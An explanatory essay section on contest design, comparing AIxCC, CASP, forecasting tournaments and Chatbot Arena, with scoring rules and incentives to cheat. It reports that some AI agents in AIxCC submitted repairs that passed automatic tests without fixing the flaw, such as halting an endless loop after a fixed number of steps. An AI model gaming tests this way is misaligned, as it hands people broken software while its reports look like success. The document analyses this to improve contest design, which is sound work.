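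Periodic auctions let investors avoid the speed race, but they don't end it. On a continuous order book, a faster firm can still take a market maker's outdated offers before the market maker can cancel them, and exchanges can still sell speed to both. Auctions may have spread alongside continuous trading because a full switch would cost exchanges so much.

OneChronos, a venue that holds only auctions, may soon join them. It received approval from the Financial Conduct Authority in late 2025 and planned to open in 2026, according to Bossard's *Periodic auctions*. Budish and colleagues expect this kind of newcomer to innovate because it has no income from the speed race to protect. If their model also holds for Europe, OneChronos should win a good deal of business from continuous trading, and larger exchanges should then copy it.

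## Prize contests, forecasting tournaments and leaderboards

Stock exchanges make money from the speed race, so they have a reason to keep it going. A contest organiser usually wants good work and can write the rules before anyone enters. The table compares four contests that AI systems have entered.

| Contest | What earns points | Who checks it | What the losers' work is worth | How an entrant could cheat |
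|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Finding and repairing software flaws | Automatic tests, then people | All finalists publish their systems | Submit repairs that pass the tests but don't fix the flaw |
| CASP | Predicting the shapes of proteins | Independent scientists with laboratory results | It helps the field learn which methods work | Get hold of the laboratory results early |
| Forecasting tournaments | Giving accurate probabilities | Anyone, once the outcome is known | Users can combine it with the winner's | Exaggerate to win a prize for first place |
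| Chatbot Arena | Writing answers that people prefer | The people who vote | Little, if the scores stay private | Test many versions and publish only the best |

### Finding and repairing software flaws

The US military research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the contest. Its authors include organisers and members of three finalist teams, one of which won.

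The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs. They wrote most of these flaws by hand, so that no language model could have seen the answers in training. A system could earn points in four ways:

- 1 to 2 points for proving that a flaw exists, with an input that makes the program crash or misbehave
- 3 to 6 points for a repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working
- 0.5 to 1 point for judging correctly whether another tool's warning is genuine
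- up to 7 points for linking the findings about one flaw into a single report, or a loss of up to 7 for linking them wrongly

The organisers set these weights by how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. False reports waste a lot of developers' time but take up almost none of the sender's. According to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its reward scheme for reported bugs after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

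AIxCC penalized teams for inaccurate submissions. A team lost 6% of its points on a task if half its submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were. The penalty was mild, but it decided second place. Before penalties, the security company Theori led its rival Trail of Bits by 227 points to 220. Theori then lost 16 points and finished third, winning $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

### What the final produced

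The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and repaired 25%.

Team Atlanta won with 393 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. The final ran for about 143 hours, and three of the systems largely stopped scoring partway through. Two of them probably failed because one program took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. A single standard technique could find about half of the planted flaws, so a simple system that kept running could have finished in the top three.

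Automatic tests were a poor check on repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two simpler AI agents and had experts read every repair that passed the tests, and between 38% and 46% of these repairs were wrong. Some agents stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without fixing its cause. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers inspected repairs from the final by hand after the contest. Even the top two teams had got 16% to 21% of theirs wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests could have systems attack each other's repairs, which would give rivals a reason to do some of this checking.

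The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, or about $152 per successful submission, according to AIxCC's results presentation. Several teams could earn points for the same flaw, so that figure understates the cost per distinct flaw. The total comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team repaired. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems, towards which each finalist had received $2 million. Trail of Bits (2025) calculates that Team Atlanta, the winner, spent $263 per point, compared with $151 for Theori.

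The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had repaired 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that engineers eventually reproduced 27. Some of these were not security problems by the affected project's standards, and developers had already fixed others. The contest still made software safer for people who had no part in it.

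### What became of the systems

DARPA (2024) required AIxCC finalists to publish their systems under an open-source licence. The contest's public archive also includes the challenges and infrastructure.

Chin and colleagues found that more than half a year after the final, all seven published systems were still "largely unusable" outside the teams that built them. The teams had designed them for the contest's cloud servers, which no longer existed, and the winning system alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. This assessment may be too harsh, since Trail of Bits offers a version of its system that runs on a laptop, and Chin and colleagues themselves list standalone versions of three systems. They had also built a tool, OSS-CRS, to solve the problem they describe.

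OSS-CRS lets the contest systems run, separately or together, on ordinary computers. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 programs. The paper also reports that choosing among repairs from several systems was consistently at least as accurate as relying on the best single system. The losing systems are therefore useful even to someone who already has the winning one.

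A contest that kept only the winning entry would have lost the later finds of FuzzingBrain, whose team came fourth and won none of the three final prizes. FuzzingBrain has done even better since the contest. By Woeste's count, it has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36.

AI companies have since moved well beyond the 2025 final. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a system that confirmed 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and wrote repairs for them, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The count is OpenAI's own, and the flaws differ in kind from those in AIxCC, so the costs aren't directly comparable. Trail of Bits helped OpenAI start a programme to repair open-source software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*. It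 is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the contest.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can be slow, so scientists have long tried to predict it from the order of its amino acids. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested their methods every two years since 1994.

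Laboratories tell the organisers about unpublished structures that they have solved or are about to solve. Entrants receive only the sequences and have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures without knowing who made each prediction, as *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains.

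*Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula for one of the main scores. The assessors calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions, then average the four percentages. An entrant can't improve this score by presenting a prediction well, and the only obvious way to cheat is to get the unpublished structure.

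At the 2020 contest, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 far outperformed everyone else. On one measure, which runs from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.91 over 87 targets, while the next-best group listed in *Protein Structure Prediction* averaged 0.74. For proteins with no known relative to copy from, the scores were 0.84 and 0.61. Scientists had good reason to believe the result at once, because DeepMind hadn't chosen the proteins and couldn't have looked up the answers. They would have been right to be more sceptical if the company had tested the program itself.

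*Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023) reports that no group stood out at the next contest, in 2022, and that most of the best ones used AlphaFold 2 in some way. DeepMind had published the program's code, so its rivals could build on it. DeepMind might have developed AlphaFold without CASP, but the contest let it prove how good the program was, and everyone else could see from the results which method to copy.

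### Why a squared-error score rewards honesty

In a forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for events such as an election result, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcome is known. A common score is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability $p$ but reports $y$. The penalty is $(1-y)^2$ if the event happens and $y^2$ if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a penalty of

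$$p(1-y)^2 + (1-p)y^2 = (y-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on the forecaster's report. The term $(y-p)^2$ is smallest, at zero, when $y = p$, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting what they believe. If they believe the probability is 80%, the expected penalty is 0.16 for reporting 80%, 0.17 for reporting 90% and 0.20 for reporting 100%.

Squaring the error matters. If the penalty were the size of the error, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.32 from reporting 80% and 0.20 from claiming certainty, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty. The peer-scoring method for AI reviewers described earlier rewards honesty for the same reason as the Brier score.

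### Why a single prize rewards exaggeration

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. But when they compete for a single prize, they want the best chance of beating everyone else, so honest reporting may not be their best strategy.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever it does happen. By her own estimate, this raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%, although it also raises her expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.1825.

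Asking more questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a tournament has five unrelated questions, and every entrant correctly believes that each event has an 80% chance of happening. Someone who claims to be certain of all five has a 33% chance of getting a perfect score and beating every honest entrant. Against a hundred honest entrants, an honest forecast would have a far smaller chance of winning. Because there is only one prize, forecasters as a group gain nothing from exaggerating, while anyone who relies on the winning forecast gets a worse one.

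People do exploit this. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results explained that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then looked for the forecast with the best chance of winning a prize. That was sensible for him, but predicting his rivals did nothing to improve his predictions about basketball.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for choosing a single winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy only if it involves chance. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is (1 + own score − rival's score) / 2, where a score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. In the example above, honestly reporting 80% now gives the first forecaster an expected 50.5% chance of winning, compared with 49.4% if she reports 95%.

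But both chances are close to 50%, and few sponsors want to choose a winner almost at random. If there are many unrelated questions, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

Sharing the prize money is simpler. In the Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Sharing still gives forecasters some reason to favour unlikely outcomes if the organiser divides each entrant's score by the total, because a point is then worth more when rivals do badly.

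Exaggeration can sometimes help the people who use the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. Averages tend to be too cautious, and exaggeration can compensate for that. However, a user who has honest forecasts can make the same correction and choose its size.

### How well AI systems forecast

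Metaculus (2026) offers $175,000 a year in prizes for AI forecasting bots. Nobody knows the answers when the bots make their forecasts, so no model can have memorised them.

Forecasting bots have improved quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer lead is far from statistically significant ($p = 0.935$), so the two teams may be equally good. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten.

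In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. One tournament is weak evidence, because luck strongly affects who comes first among hundreds of entrants. But in July the Forecasting Research Institute had also found that AI systems were about as good as the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) gave up his view from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with a company that makes forecasting bots, so he isn't neutral, but the scores support his new view.

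### What rival forecasts add

The squared-error score also explains why combining forecasts helps. Suppose two bots give an event probabilities of 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their penalties are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average of their forecasts is 75%, which has a penalty of 0.0625. The average forecast's penalty is never higher than the forecasters' average penalty, and the difference grows the more they disagree.

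A team can still do worse than its best forecaster, as it did here, so adding weak forecasters can make a team worse. In the summer results, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, while a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals. Rivals' forecasts are useful, but someone has to track their accuracy to know whose to use. A search platform that records which websites have delivered useful documents solves a similar problem.

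Some bot makers enter forecasting tournaments with systems that combine rival companies' models. According to Hindustan Times, one technique is to have these models gather evidence on different parts of a question and debate the answer. Companies that compete to sell the best model can thus contribute to a better forecast than any of their models would make alone.

### A leaderboard that companies could game

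Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, became the best-known public ranking of language models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to calculate ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53% of the votes between them.

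On a site that ranks models by users' votes, voters can ask about anything, so the questions keep changing, unlike those in a fixed test. But voters often can't tell whether an answer is correct. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, found a more basic problem. The site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

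Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, but luck in the voting gives each score a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 20 points above that version's true level. A company that tests one version and publishes the result gains nothing on average. If the versions differed in quality, some of the advantage would be real, because a company that tests 27 has more chance of finding a good one. New votes after release would correct the part that came from luck, as long as the company released the version it had tested, but Singh and colleagues write that the site didn't guarantee this.

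Companies also received unequal amounts of data from the site. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the total, while the developers of 83 models with published weights (the numbers that define a model) together got less than a third. When Singh and colleagues experimentally raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to train on arena data, though the experiment doesn't prove that any of them did.

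Most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they started the study after one of those models appeared in fewer contests than they expected. They disclose this, and they tested private versions themselves to measure the advantage of doing so. In December 2024, the site's operators published a policy that promised to show models at a consistent rate. The researchers believe their questions partly prompted the policy, and they report that models were still shown at different rates afterward.

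Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model anonymous before its release. Publishing all the scores would preserve most of those uses and make a lucky result easier to recognise.

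### Why the other contests were harder to game

Chatbot Arena is the only one of the four where opinion alone decides the score. A protein's shape and an election's result don't depend on what the entrants say about them. AIxCC is in between, because its tests could accept a bad repair and experts were needed to catch the ones that passed. Euro NCAP's crash ratings for cars worked partly because the testers, rather than the manufacturers, decided what counted as safe.

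In the arena, a company also faced no penalty for a failure it could hide. In AIxCC a wrong submission lowered a team's score, and a forecaster can't take back a bad forecast once the outcome is known. Forecasting tournaments would have the same problem as the arena if someone could enter 27 bots under different names and advertise only the winner. Any contest that lets entrants choose which results count will partly reward them for making more attempts.

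The organisers' interests also differed. DARPA paid the teams and did not need to please any one of them. A leaderboard's operators need popular models to attract visitors, so they have a reason to accommodate the companies that supply those models. Singh and colleagues suggest that the arena's problems may have built up gradually through concessions to large companies, without anyone intending to rig the ranking.

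Finally, a contest benefits more people if the losers' work remains useful after it ends. All four contests gave special rewards or status to the winner, which fits poorly with the third of the four conditions. This did less harm in AIxCC, CASP and forecasting because others could use what the entrants produced. By contrast, a private arena score helps only the company that tested the model.

### Good for science, but still part of a race

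Even a well-run contest can add to the race between AI developers. In Gan's model, a larger prize for arriving first makes every developer go faster. A high place on a famous leaderboard can bring a company customers, press coverage and investment. An honest ranking would direct those rewards to companies with better models, but it wouldn't reduce the rewards.

Publication reduces the winner's head start, as it does in Gan's model, but AIxCC's publication rule applied only to the teams' own code. The systems depended on language models that their developers kept private, and about 94% of the teams' spending on these models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Only one team used an open model it had adapted itself.

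A contest's scoring also matters. AIxCC gave three times as many points for repairing a flaw as for proving it existed, which pushed teams towards defence. But a system usually has to find a flaw before repairing it, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adapt the published designs to break into software. The public's gain therefore depends on maintainers installing the repairs before attackers find the same flaws.
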